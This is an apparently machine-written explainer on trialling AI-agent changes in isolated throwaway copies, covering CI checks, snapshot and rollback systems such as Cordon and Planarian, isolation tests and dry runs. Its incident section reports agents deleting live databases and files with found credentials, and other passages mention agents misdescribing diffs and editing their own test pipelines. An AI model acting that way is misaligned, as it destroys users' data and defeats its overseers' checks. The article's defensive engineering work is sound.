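# Testing AI-proposed changes in a throwaway copy before they go live

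## What a trial in a throwaway copy is meant to establish

In software engineering, an AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit a system. Some teams let agents work on the live system, also called production, which has the real users, data and money. A bad edit there can stop a service or destroy data, so a cautious team has the agent propose its change instead of making it, and tries the proposal somewhere harmless first. One such place is a throwaway copy, an isolated reproduction of part of the live system that is made for a single trial and then deleted.

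A trial in a throwaway copy can show that the system's software is able to read the change, that reading it triggers no hidden action, that the agent had permission to make it, and that the changed copy passes its tests. This does not establish that the change is safe. The test results in particular describe only the copy, and how far they apply to the live system depends on how similar the two are. Making them identical would mean paying for a second live system.

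### One change, from proposal to live system

Suppose a web service runs as 40 identical processes, called instances, which share the incoming traffic and use one database. Opening a connection takes time, so each instance opens a pool of 20 connections when it starts and reuses them for incoming requests. The live service therefore holds 40 × 20 = 800 connections, and the database accepts at most 1,000. At busy hours, some requests wait too long for a free connection and time out. An agent finds the timeouts in the logs and proposes increasing each pool to 50 connections.

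The agent writes its proposal as a diff, a line-by-line list of what the change removes and adds. Here the diff changes one line, from 20 to 50. On a platform such as GitHub, the diff goes into a pull request, which keeps the edit, its description and any discussion together until somebody accepts or refuses it. Some teams ask for more than a diff. In vllm-project's *feat* (2026), an open feature request for software that routes queries between language models, the developers want every configuration change from an agent to include its rationale, the data behind it, its expected effect on the system's metrics, and what an operator would need to undo it.

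An automated pipeline then makes the copy. In this example the copy has two instances, which are enough to start the software and send it requests. Forty would cost about as much as the live service. Next come the pre-merge checks, which are the tests a change must pass before the team accepts it. Engineers call this stage continuous integration. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) describes it as automatically verifying code by building and testing it, after which continuous delivery takes the result to production.

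If the checks pass and any required reviewer agrees, the change merges into the version that the team will deploy. In most set-ups, users can't notice any difference until that version is released. A careful release goes to a few instances first and to the rest later, while people or monitoring software watch the error rates. If the rates climb, the operators roll back to the earlier version.

The trial comes early because a change that fails in the copy wastes only a few minutes of computing, while one that fails after release harms users. A trial that altered the live system would defeat this purpose. The vllm-project acceptance criteria therefore include this condition: "Rejected proposals leave no runtime side effects."

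### What agents ask to change

Most of what agents submit is ordinary program code. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, sorted 21,855 merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025 by the files they touched. Of these, 63% changed application code and no infrastructure, and another 25% changed only documentation, tests or the files that pin library versions. Just under 9% changed the infrastructure that builds, deploys or hosts the software, and about half of those also changed application code. Changes to configuration in a looser sense are more common. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* found that 8,031 of 33,596 agent pull requests (24%) modified files in YAML, a plain-text format widely used for settings.

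Infrastructure changes deserve separate treatment because teams now describe servers, networks and access rights in text files that a tool such as Terraform turns into real resources, so one edited line can open a network path or start a machine that costs money every hour. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests, using a language model to label most of them and people to audit the labels. Among pull requests from developers whose commits carried traces of an agent, about 11% dealt mainly with identity and access, and about 10% with storage and data. About 14% broadened permissions, compared with 10% for human authors, but the margins of error are too wide to establish a difference. Of the pull requests in the agent group that removed resources or moved them to another platform or tool,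 roughly a quarter might have destroyed stored data. The paper calls this figure tentative because its validation sample contained only three such cases.

A database migration, which changes the structure in which a system stores its data, is a special case of the same danger. If the migration deleted a column, last week's code is still easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't bring back the deleted data.

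Agents also propose changes to themselves. The software around a language model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and permissions goes by the name of harness, and an agent with access to its own harness can edit its prompts and code. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the cleanest statement of what a trial of any such edit is after. Let A be the current agent, c a proposed modification, and J(A) the average reward that A earns over the tasks its users bring. Adoption is reliable only if

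J(A with c) > J(A).

Nobody can observe J directly, because it ranges over all the tasks that users will bring. The trial instead compares the two agents on a validation set, a sample of tasks, and its usefulness depends on how well that sample represents the tasks users will bring. *PACE* (2026), a system in which a small language model rewrites its own prompts and problem-solving code, puts edits to that code through a syntax check and a comparison on 12 fixed examples. With 12 examples, a single answer moves measured accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. These checks will stop an edit that breaks the solver outright, but they are poor at detecting one that makes it slightly worse.

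### Where a change can be tried

Engineers can try a change in several ways before everyone receives it, and they use the names for these methods loosely. The methods differ in what is real in the trial and who is harmed if the change is bad.

| Kind of trial | What is real | Who is harmed if the change is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The text of the change and the recorded state of the system; the change itself never takes effect | Nobody |
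| Throwaway copy | The changed software, actually running; load, data and neighbouring services are reduced or imitated | Nobody, if the isolation holds |
| Staging environment | The changed software, running beside other teams' pending changes in a long-lived copy | Colleagues who share the environment |
| Shadow run | The changed software and real inputs, recorded or copied from the live system; no output reaches a user | Nobody, if every write stays contained |
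| Canary | Everything, for a small part of the live system | The users whose requests reach that part |

A dry run uses a tool to predict what a change would do. Terraform, for instance, can list the resources that it would create, alter or delete. The prediction covers only what the tool is built to predict. For the pool change, a dry run would report that a setting goes from 20 to 50, which the diff already shows.

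The throwaway copy runs the changed software. It differs from a staging environment mainly because it is short-lived and isn't shared. A staging environment stays up for months and collects leftover data, manual fixes and half-finished work from several teams, so somebody else's change may cause a success or failure there. A fresh copy with only one change makes the result easier to attribute.

In a shadow run, the changed version receives copies of real users' inputs while the unchanged version continues to answer them. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable services, calls this copying of traffic "teeing". A shadow run can take place inside a throwaway copy, so the rows of the table are not mutually exclusive. The main weakness of a shadow run is that its effects may not stay contained. Google warns that artificial load on a billing system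 could lead to real charges on customers' cards, and copied traffic carries the same risk if a write or an outgoing call reaches a live system.

A canary differs from a trial in a throwaway copy because it happens after the merge and on real users. Google defines it as "a partial and time-limited deployment of a change" and an evaluation used to decide whether the rollout continues. A faulty change does more damage when the canary receives a larger share of traffic, so operators keep that share small.

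Trials further down the table are more informative, but their failures begin to affect people. Google's engineers acknowledge that the earlier trials are not enough, because test environments are never identical to production, tests do not cover every scenario, and some defects will get through. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company codebase whose first version, about 241,000 lines, was built by an AI agent on a separate platform. Many of that version's defects surfaced only under production load and real data. A throwaway copy is still worth using, because a change that cannot start on two instances should not reach a canary, and testing it in the copy exposes that failure with almost no harm.

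### A requirement older than AI agents

Testing changes outside the live system was an engineering rule well before language models wrote any of them. The standard statement of the rule is control CM-4(1) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It calls for organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before implementing them in an operational one, "looking for security and privacy impacts due to flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice."

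The control's last two words extend it to changes whose author did not mean well, so it already covers an author whose intentions nobody can inspect.

NIST also defines "separate": activity in the test environment must not affect the operational environment, and information from the operational environment must not leak into the test environment by accident. People who build throwaway copies tend to forget the second requirement, which a copy filled with real customer records violates before any test starts. The separation may be physical or logical. If it is only logical, as with two virtual machines on one computer, the organisation has to decide how strong the barrier should be.

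NIST published the current edition in September 2020, and its list of revisions for the August 2025 release shows no change to this control, CM-4(1). The requirement is older than the current edition, since STIG Viewer, a site that republishes such controls, has an earlier version that is almost the same but mentions only security. The control doesn't apply to every system. Open Security Architecture, another public index of the catalogue, lists it under the High baseline, which is the set of controls for systems whose failure would do the most serious damage.

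Two neighbouring controls in NIST's catalogue pair a trial in a copy with a check on the live system. CM-3(2) requires organisations to test and validate changes before finalising them. Its commentary refers to operational systems "replicated to the extent feasible", so NIST expected the copy to be incomplete. CM-4(2) requires organisations to verify after the change that the affected safeguards work as intended in the operational system.

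### What changes when the author is an AI

Agent-written changes differ from human ones most plainly in volume. Barrak and colleagues counted fewer than 100 agent-written infrastructure pull requests per month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. These pull requests are also longer, with a median of 302 lines when a developer submitted the agent's work and 247 when the agent was openly the author, compared with 71 for humans.

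Reviewers do not appear to have kept up. Soualhi and Suleiman studied outside contributors, who cannot change a project directly, and found that someone else reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. Among agent pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure, between 43% and 56%, depending on the dataset, merged without a comment or review from another person, half of them within about half an hour. These figures cover only merged changes from the summer of 2025, and the 56% figure is based on 80 pull requests. When nobody reads a change, automated checks are the only scrutiny it gets before release. Dauginis and Chen, engineers at the delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens, write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that careful human inspection has so far kept AI-written code from lowering quality there, but they also want lighter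 mechanisms in place for when it no longer can.

A language model's mistakes often look like correct changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones and found that the agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly better. The match was based on similarity of wording, which is a weak measure of honesty, and agents do occasionally misdescribe their own diffs, according to the literature review in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). Still, a reviewer who relies on a muddled description as a warning sign will get fewer warnings. Agents' infrastructure changes are not necessarily worse than people's. When Barrak and colleagues paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects, 10.4% of the agents' and 10.3% of the humans' introduced at least one of six wasteful or fragile patterns. The pool change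 is a good example of what makes review hard. It sets a valid number in the right file, its description is truthful, and the fault it is meant to fix is real.

The difference that matters most for the trial is that the agent proposing a change may also run the tests. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* describes a company where the agent implements each non-trivial change against a failing test and verifies it with a regression test, which guards against the fault's return. The agent works with elevated permissions and commits under the engineer's name. Writing tests first is good practice for people and probably for agents. But when the same person or agent writes both the change and the test, the test reflects the same idea of what could go wrong.

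An agent can also edit the pipeline that decides which tests run. By Soualhi and Suleiman's counts, 3 to 4% of merged agent pull requests changed both application code and the pipeline's own files. They call the result a "circular verification failure", where a change passes a check that it has itself altered. This can happen without bad intent. An agent asked to fix timeouts will naturally test whether requests still time out, and with a pool of 50 on two instances, that test covers only what the agent had already thought of.

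## Making the copy and keeping it apart from the live system

The web service with the connection pool consists of files, running processes, a database and the outside services it calls, such as a payment company. No single tool copies all four, so a team chooses a method for each, and every method leaves something out.

The copy also has to stay separate from the live system, but this conflicts with making it faithful. The more completely a team copies a system, the more likely it is to include the passwords and connections that lead back to the original.

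### Files and processes

Git, the version-control tool that most software teams use, stores a project's history in a repository. A branch is a separate line of changes in that history, and a worktree is an extra folder that holds one branch, so an agent can edit files there while people keep working in the main folder. Creating a worktree takes seconds. The new folder contains every file that Git tracks but not the rest, which usually include installed libraries, generated files and local settings. Git records whether a file is executable but not its other permissions.

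A worktree is convenient but offers no protection. A program started in one has all of its user's normal permissions, so it can open files elsewhere on the machine. Worktrees also share one repository, so damage to it affects all of them.

A copy-on-write snapshot is more complete because it includes untracked files and permissions. A filesystem such as ZFS can make one almost instantly, since it copies no data at first. The copy and the original share the same blocks on disk. When a block changes in one, the filesystem writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old version for the other, so the copy uses extra space only for what changes. The copy also includes any password or access token left on the disk.

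The usual method for processes is a container, which gives a program its own view of the files, the network and other processes while sharing the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A small virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program to break out, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Both methods normally start the software afresh, so the copy has the right code and settings but lacks what the live processes have built up over weeks, such as full caches or a slow memory leak.

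A Linux tool called CRIU can copy a running process by saving its memory, open files and network connections to disk and restoring them later. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used CRIU to save the state of an agent's workspace between steps. Copying a live process is usually a bad way to test a change, because the process's memory may hold live passwords and the changed software has to start from the beginning anyway.

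### Databases and outside services

If the service's database holds 500 GB, a full copy needs another 500 GB and may take hours to make. Some databases, including Neon and Dolt, offer branches instead, which apply copy-on-write to stored records. Neon is based on PostgreSQL, which stores data in 8 KB pages, so 500 GB is about 61 million pages. A branch shares all of them with its parent at first. If a trial changes 10,000 pages, the branch needs about 80 MB of new storage. A migration that rewrites every row changes nearly every page, so the branch then needs about as much storage as a full copy.

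A branch copies the structure and contents of the database at one moment. It doesn't include other users' ongoing reads and writes, which compete with a change in the live database, and it goes out of date as those users keep working.

The copy also contains real customer records, which NIST's definition of a separate test environment excludes. Teams deal with this by masking, which means replacing names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. The replacements must be consistent, so that a customer who appears in two tables remains the same customer. Masking tends to remove odd values, such as a very long surname or a date in the wrong format, which often break migrations. Because masking also rewrites many database pages, a sensible arrangement is to mask one full copy, perhaps every night, and make each trial's branch from that.

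Outside services, such as a payment company, can't be copied, so the copy needs a substitute for each one. The simplest is a stub, a small program that returns a fixed answer to each kind of request. It shows whether the changed software sends well-formed requests, but its answers are only as realistic as its author made them. A recording replays answers that the real service once gave. These are realistic, but a recording has no answer for requests that the old software never sent, and a change may well produce new ones. Many providers also offer test accounts, where the provider's own software responds but no real money or messages move. A test account is the closest of the three to the real service, but its limits and data may differ, and somebody has to keep its credentials apart from the live ones.

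### Cordon, which holds back a whole task

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team's Slack channel. The logs contain an API key, a secret that lets programs use a service, and the message is based on those logs, so it could expose the key. Reading logs and telling colleagues about an outage are both ordinary, so a check that examines each step alone would probably approve them all. The paper states formally that a check cannot reliably block a harmful history and allow a harmless one if the two look identical to it.

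Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. It intercepts each tool call once the arguments are known but before the call has any effect. It treats the whole task as a transaction, an idea from databases in which a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

When the agent writes or deletes a local file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this version, so it sees its own edits while everyone else still sees the original. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, the action goes into an outbox and waits. Cordon also records which results came from which earlier ones, so the Slack message stays linked to the logs even if the agent has paraphrased them. When the task is ready, Cordon validates all of it at once. The rule for letting a task T take effect is

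commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D).

C stands for the current constraints, which are what the user wants, what authority the agent has and what the system's policy allows. E is the set of outward actions, which must all still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. If the task passes, Cordon copies the shadow changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

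Running a command in the shadow state can reveal effects that aren't apparent from its text. In one of the paper's cases, an agent reads a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command. The command adds a line to a configuration path for SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Cordon detected the write in the shadow state and blocked it.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while imitations of existing defences, including checks on tool calls, sandbox rules and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

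The 45 of 45 result is good evidence that the mechanism works on the faults it was built for, but it doesn't give a catch rate for faults in general, because the same team designed both Cordon and the workflows, and the five risks closely match the rules Cordon enforces. The competing defences were the team's own adaptations and may be weaker than the products they represent. The suite also can't measure false alarms, because every workflow in it is risky. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other.

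The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when an approver allowed every risky action. It took 23.6 seconds when the approver refused them, because the task ended early.

Chen and colleagues also tested recovery with five scripted failures, each run three times. Cordon's rollback alone took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the interrupted task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, mostly because it ignores untracked files, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. Resetting the repository and deleting untracked files worked in 12 trials but couldn't repair changed file permissions. Including the failed step and the check that work could resume, Cordon took about 179 milliseconds and the Git methods took between 100 and 112.

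Cordon's guarantees cover only what passes through it. They don't extend to unsupported plugins, tools whose side effects it can't detect, or outside services that change on their own. In these cases it blocks the action or records what it can for a later audit. It also can't recall a message after releasing it. The outbox seems a poor fit for requests whose answers the agent needs before its next step, because a request waiting in the outbox has no answer yet. A stub or a test account has to supply one instead.

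### Saving, forking and restoring an agent's work

Cordon's rollback covers local files but not the memory of running processes. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, covers both, along with some changes in outside services. It can take a snapshot of the agent's environment, roll back to an earlier snapshot, or fork a snapshot into a separate branch where the agent tries something else.

All the layers of a snapshot have to capture the same moment. If Planarian saved the files at noon and the database's state a minute later, the snapshot might combine states that never existed together, such as a report that disagrees with its data. Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes the processes, saves memory and files, records how many outside calls the agent has made, and then lets the processes continue. The same precaution makes sense for any copy assembled from several layers.

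Planarian can't freeze or save a database that belongs to somebody else, so it relies on compensating actions, which are new requests that reverse earlier ones. When an agent sends a SQL statement that changes a table, Planarian saves the old values, runs the statement, and saves the keys of the affected rows, all in one database transaction. To roll back, it works backwards through the agent's requests, restoring the old values and deleting the added rows. It rejects any request that it can't reverse.

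Compensation reverses a change in the real service, so it can't replace a copy. Anyone who uses the database can read the altered rows or act on them before the change is reversed. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else can affect the data the agent uses, which is reasonable for a test account but false for a live customer database. Two forks that share an outside database would also overwrite each other's work, so Planarian cuts a fork off from any service that offers only compensation. A fork can use a remote database only if the database itself supports branches.

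Snapshots of this kind add so little time that it is practical to take one after every tool call. In replays of recorded agent runs, Planarian added about 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and under 3% for 16 build and configuration tasks. Saving everything each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. Planarian is faster because it saves only what has changed and works while the agent waits for the language model.

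Restoring an agent's saved state, even perfectly, does not undo what the agent has done in the outside world. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the saved state to look at supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

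The proposed remedy is to keep a record, outside the agent's control, of what the agent has already received permission to do. The record must also show which requests refer to the same real action. Otherwise, the software can't determine whether "approve purchase 42" in a restored copy repeats the old request or makes a new one. Before a fork, restore or merge takes effect, a checker works out every order in which the remaining calls could finish without breaking the policy.

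The checker can reject a combination of two plans that are each acceptable alone. Suppose a normal release needs approval before deployment, while an emergency release deploys first and files a report afterwards. The checker rejects a workflow that must keep both options open, because deploying first rules out the normal release and forbidding deployment before approval rules out the emergency one.

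For workflows with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took at most about 53 milliseconds to accept a request and about 6 milliseconds to reject one. Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that the checker's core is correct. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the trusted software. If the agent can reach a service by another route, the record is incomplete and the checker's answer may be wrong.

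### How a trial reaches the live system

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was working on a staging environment when it ran into mismatched credentials, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.

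Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events. The request had a valid token, and Railway's programming interface carried out such deletions at once, although its website delayed them by 48 hours. The two accounts differ over the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but apart from permissions for third-party apps, the types Abdelwahab lists differ in which resources they can reach, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any as limited to managing domains.

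Reports also disagree about what PocketOS lost. Crane wrote that the company was running on a three-month-old backup, with later bookings missing, and Techzine reported that the recent data could not be fully recovered. But Railway kept a separate set of disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane confirming the recovery. PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of its data, though the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway. Before the recovery, rental businesses spent a weekend with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

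Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API, but the delay does not protect against every kind of data loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer with the username docrocket-mad later asked for the same rescue after a database command erased the tables inside an intact volume. The reply on Railway's forum was that the safeguard covers deleted volumes but not commands run inside the database.

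When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the action, but isolation failed whether or not this explanation was accurate. The agent was supposed to be working on staging, yet it could read a token with power over the live system, and its network connection let it use the token.

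Changes made in a copy can also reach the live system through file links. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of that report, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in place. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The project's Git repository was also damaged, so its history could not be used to restore the files. The junctions appear to be the cause, but the whole account rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

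In July 2026, an AI agent reset a developer's live database by using it as a disposable one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes an agent with direct access to a personal website's database at the hosting company Supabase. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. The command needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files, but the agent gave it the live database's address. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two were lost completely because the outdated migration files didn't include them. Much of the data was recovered from backups and other sources. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 has no scratch database or reset command.

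Organisations with far more resources make the same kind of mistake. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

### Testing the isolation

A pipeline can test the barrier every time it makes a copy, before the agent's change runs. Three conditions come first.

- **Credentials.** The copy has its own, and they have no rights over the live system. The pipeline searches the copy's files and settings for any others and asks the provider what each one can do. The purpose somebody had in mind for a token is no guide, as PocketOS found. Which permissions the agent should have in the first place is a matter for the authority rules.
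- **Storage.** No volume or folder belongs to both systems, and no link inside the copy points outside it.
- **Network.** Connections are closed by default, with named exceptions for the database branch and the stubs. Cordon's sandbox for commands works like this, using a list of permitted hosts when a tool needs the network.

Once the copy is set up this way, the pipeline tests whether the barrier works. The team creates a few decoys in the live system that nothing depends on, such as an empty volume and a table with one row, and the pipeline tries to change them from inside the copy. One failed attempt isn't enough, because a misspelt request also fails, and a closed network can block a request even when the copy holds a token that could change the live system. The pipeline makes four attempts to tell these possibilities apart.

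| Where the write comes from | Network | Credential | Required result | What a wrong result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy, as configured | Closed | The copy's own | Fails | The copy can change the live system |
| The copy | Open to the decoy | Every credential found in the copy | Fails | A credential in the copy has live powers |
| The copy | Closed | One valid for the decoy only | Fails | The network barrier doesn't work |
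| Outside the copy | Open | One valid for the decoy only | Succeeds | The request is faulty, so the other failures prove nothing |

After each attempt, the pipeline should check the decoy from the live system, because a request can take effect and still return an error. At PocketOS, a request to delete a decoy volume, sent with the token from the unrelated file, would have succeeded and revealed the danger while losing only an empty disk.

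The Supabase case needs a slightly different test, because the address the agent used led to the live database with no barrier to get past. To catch this, the pipeline writes a marker row through every database address in the copy's settings and then looks for the marker in the live database.

Links need more care, because running the copy's clean-up step to see whether a decoy file survives could delete the live files around it. It is safer to build a small practice folder containing a link to a decoy folder, run the clean-up program on the practice folder, and confirm that the program removes the link but leaves the decoy folder's contents alone.

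The test covers only the routes it tries, and an agent may find another during the trial. If any attempt reaches a decoy, the pipeline should stop and leave the copy in place until a person has looked at it, because deleting the copy may destroy live files.

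## Checking that the live system will be able to read the change

Once the copy is ready and its isolation has been tested, a sensible first check is whether the live software can read the edited file. A service that can't read its configuration may not start, and this fault takes little effort to find.

Suppose the web service runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, and that its settings are in this file, shown without the standard header lines:

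```yaml
instances: 40
database: orders
pool:
  min: 5
  max: 20
```

The agent's edit changes the last line to `max: 50`. The table shows five ways an edit to this file could go wrong. Each error passes all the checks above it.

| Check | Faulty edit | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `max 50` | The colon is missing, so a parser, the program that turns text into data, can't read the file |
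| Schema | `max: fifty` | The file parses, but this setting must be a whole number from 1 to 100 |
| References | `database: order` | The value is text, as it should be, but no database has that name |
| Rules across fields | `min: 60` with `max: 50` | Both numbers are in range, but the minimum exceeds the maximum |
| Dry run by the live server | `instances: 60` | The file is consistent, but a policy on the live system limits each service to 50 instances |

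A schema lists the permitted fields with their types and ranges. It should also forbid unknown fields. If the agent replaces `max: 20` with `maximum: 50`, a lenient check accepts the file, and the service may ignore the unknown field and start with its default pool size.

The result of a reference check depends on where the checker looks up the names, since a database may exist in the copy but not in the live system. Other conditions matter too. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure network equipment, gives the example of a correctly written command that turns on a routing protocol. The command fails if the routing process doesn't exist, the interface has no address, or an earlier setting conflicts with it.

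### What a dry run covers

Kubernetes stores a description of everything it should be running, and changes to that description go through the API server. In a server-side dry run, the pipeline sends this server the edited file, marked as a trial. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the result and passes it through the admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or refuse a request. It then returns the finished object without storing it. This tests the change better than a check on a developer's machine, because the live server uses its own version of the schema and the policies in force.

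Some admission controllers have side effects, such as updating a count of the resources that a team has used. The server therefore processes a dry run only if every controller involved declares that it has no side effects during dry runs. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, a dry-run request that involves an outside plug-in without this declaration fails with the error "400: Bad Request". A pipeline shouldn't treat that error as a fault in the change.

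According to the documentation of Knative, a system for running web services on Kubernetes, a dry run doesn't contact external systems or trigger the controllers that would act on the new description. A file that names a nonexistent program image can therefore pass.

Using the live server for the check also creates a security problem. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that can send a dry run can also change the live system by leaving out the dry-run option. The pipeline should send the request itself, from outside the copy, with credentials the agent can't read.

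Terraform has two commands for this kind of check. One, `terraform validate`, checks syntax, setting names, value types and whether the parts of the configuration are consistent. According to *terraform validate command*, a documentation page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, it ignores the values of variables and the current state of the infrastructure, and doesn't check anything against the cloud provider's interface.

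`terraform plan` does read the current state of the real resources before it lists the changes it would make. The list can still be wrong. In HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the company warns that other changes made in the meantime can alter the final effect, and it advises teams to check the final plan again before applying it. A plan can also include changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* attributes this to values that Terraform can't know until it starts applying the change. And the cloud provider hasn't yet agreed to anything, so it may still refuse a request because a machine image is no longer available. (A plan can even run programs, which is a matter for the purity checks.)

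### How often valid infrastructure code fails later

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often valid code fails during deployment. They had six language models write configurations for 153 tasks on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The researchers ran a format check and a schema check on each configuration, then used a sandbox account to deploy the ones that passed. Of the syntactically correct configurations, 42.7% failed during deployment. The models' first-attempt success rates, counting failures at any stage, ranged from 20.8% to 30.2%.

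The 42.7% figure reflects the test setup as well as the models' mistakes. The account started empty, so a configuration that expected an existing network or login key would fail there. The most common error, at 14.7% of the total, was a parameter with no value. Published templates had similar trouble. When Zhang and colleagues assembled their tasks, 465 templates passed the schema check, but only 200 remained after trial deployments. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better.

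Studies from 2026 used somewhat newer models but stopped at the plan, so their failure rates exclude failures during deployment. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) generated 510 configurations with each of seven models. GPT-5.4 produced the most configurations that passed `validate` (435), but 117 of these (27%) failed at `plan`. Across all seven models, 413 of the 2,132 valid configurations (19%) failed at `plan`.

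Most of those failures would be easy to fix. In 346 of the 413 cases, the configuration declared a variable without giving it a value, which a real pipeline would often supply from a separate file. The three commercial models did this more often when the prompt included an example configuration that did the same. If this was the only fault in those cases, supplying the values would lower the failure rate to about 3%. Valid code could still be insecure. WizardCoder-33B, a smaller open model, passed `validate` 397 times, but none of the configurations compared in the security analysis passed Checkov, a scanner that looks for insecure settings.

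Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, gave GPT-5.4 a different set of 186 tasks. Its configurations failed at `validate` on 28 tasks, and 14 of the remaining 158 (9%) failed at `plan`. Another 28, about one in five of those that produced a plan, broke the task's rules about what the infrastructure should contain. Some of the rules may not have been clear from the prompt. When Jouini gave an older model, GPT-4o, the text of the rules while it repaired its work, failures of this kind fell from 14 to 3.

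According to the summary of earlier benchmarks in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), syntax is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. Jouini's counts fit this, since GPT-5.4 failed 28 tasks at `validate` and 42 after it.

A check can fail for reasons unrelated to the change. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested 96 repairs that a language model had made to Terraform files with security faults, and only 39.6% produced a valid plan. But many of the files taken from real projects couldn't produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked software they depended on. Adding supporting material raised the number of real-project repairs whose plans could be compared with the originals from 14 to 45 out of 68. Benchmarks can also be faulty. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025)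 ran the reference answers of an established Terraform benchmark, and only 59% passed `plan`. A pipeline should therefore run every check on the unchanged configuration first, because a check that already fails there doesn't show that the change is at fault.

### When the checker and the live software disagree

A more serious problem is that a checker may interpret a file differently from the live system. Suppose the agent writes `max: 050`. Under YAML 1.1, a leading zero marks a number in base eight, so the value is 40. Under YAML 1.2, the value is 50. If the checker follows one version and the service follows the other, both accept the file but read different pool sizes from it.

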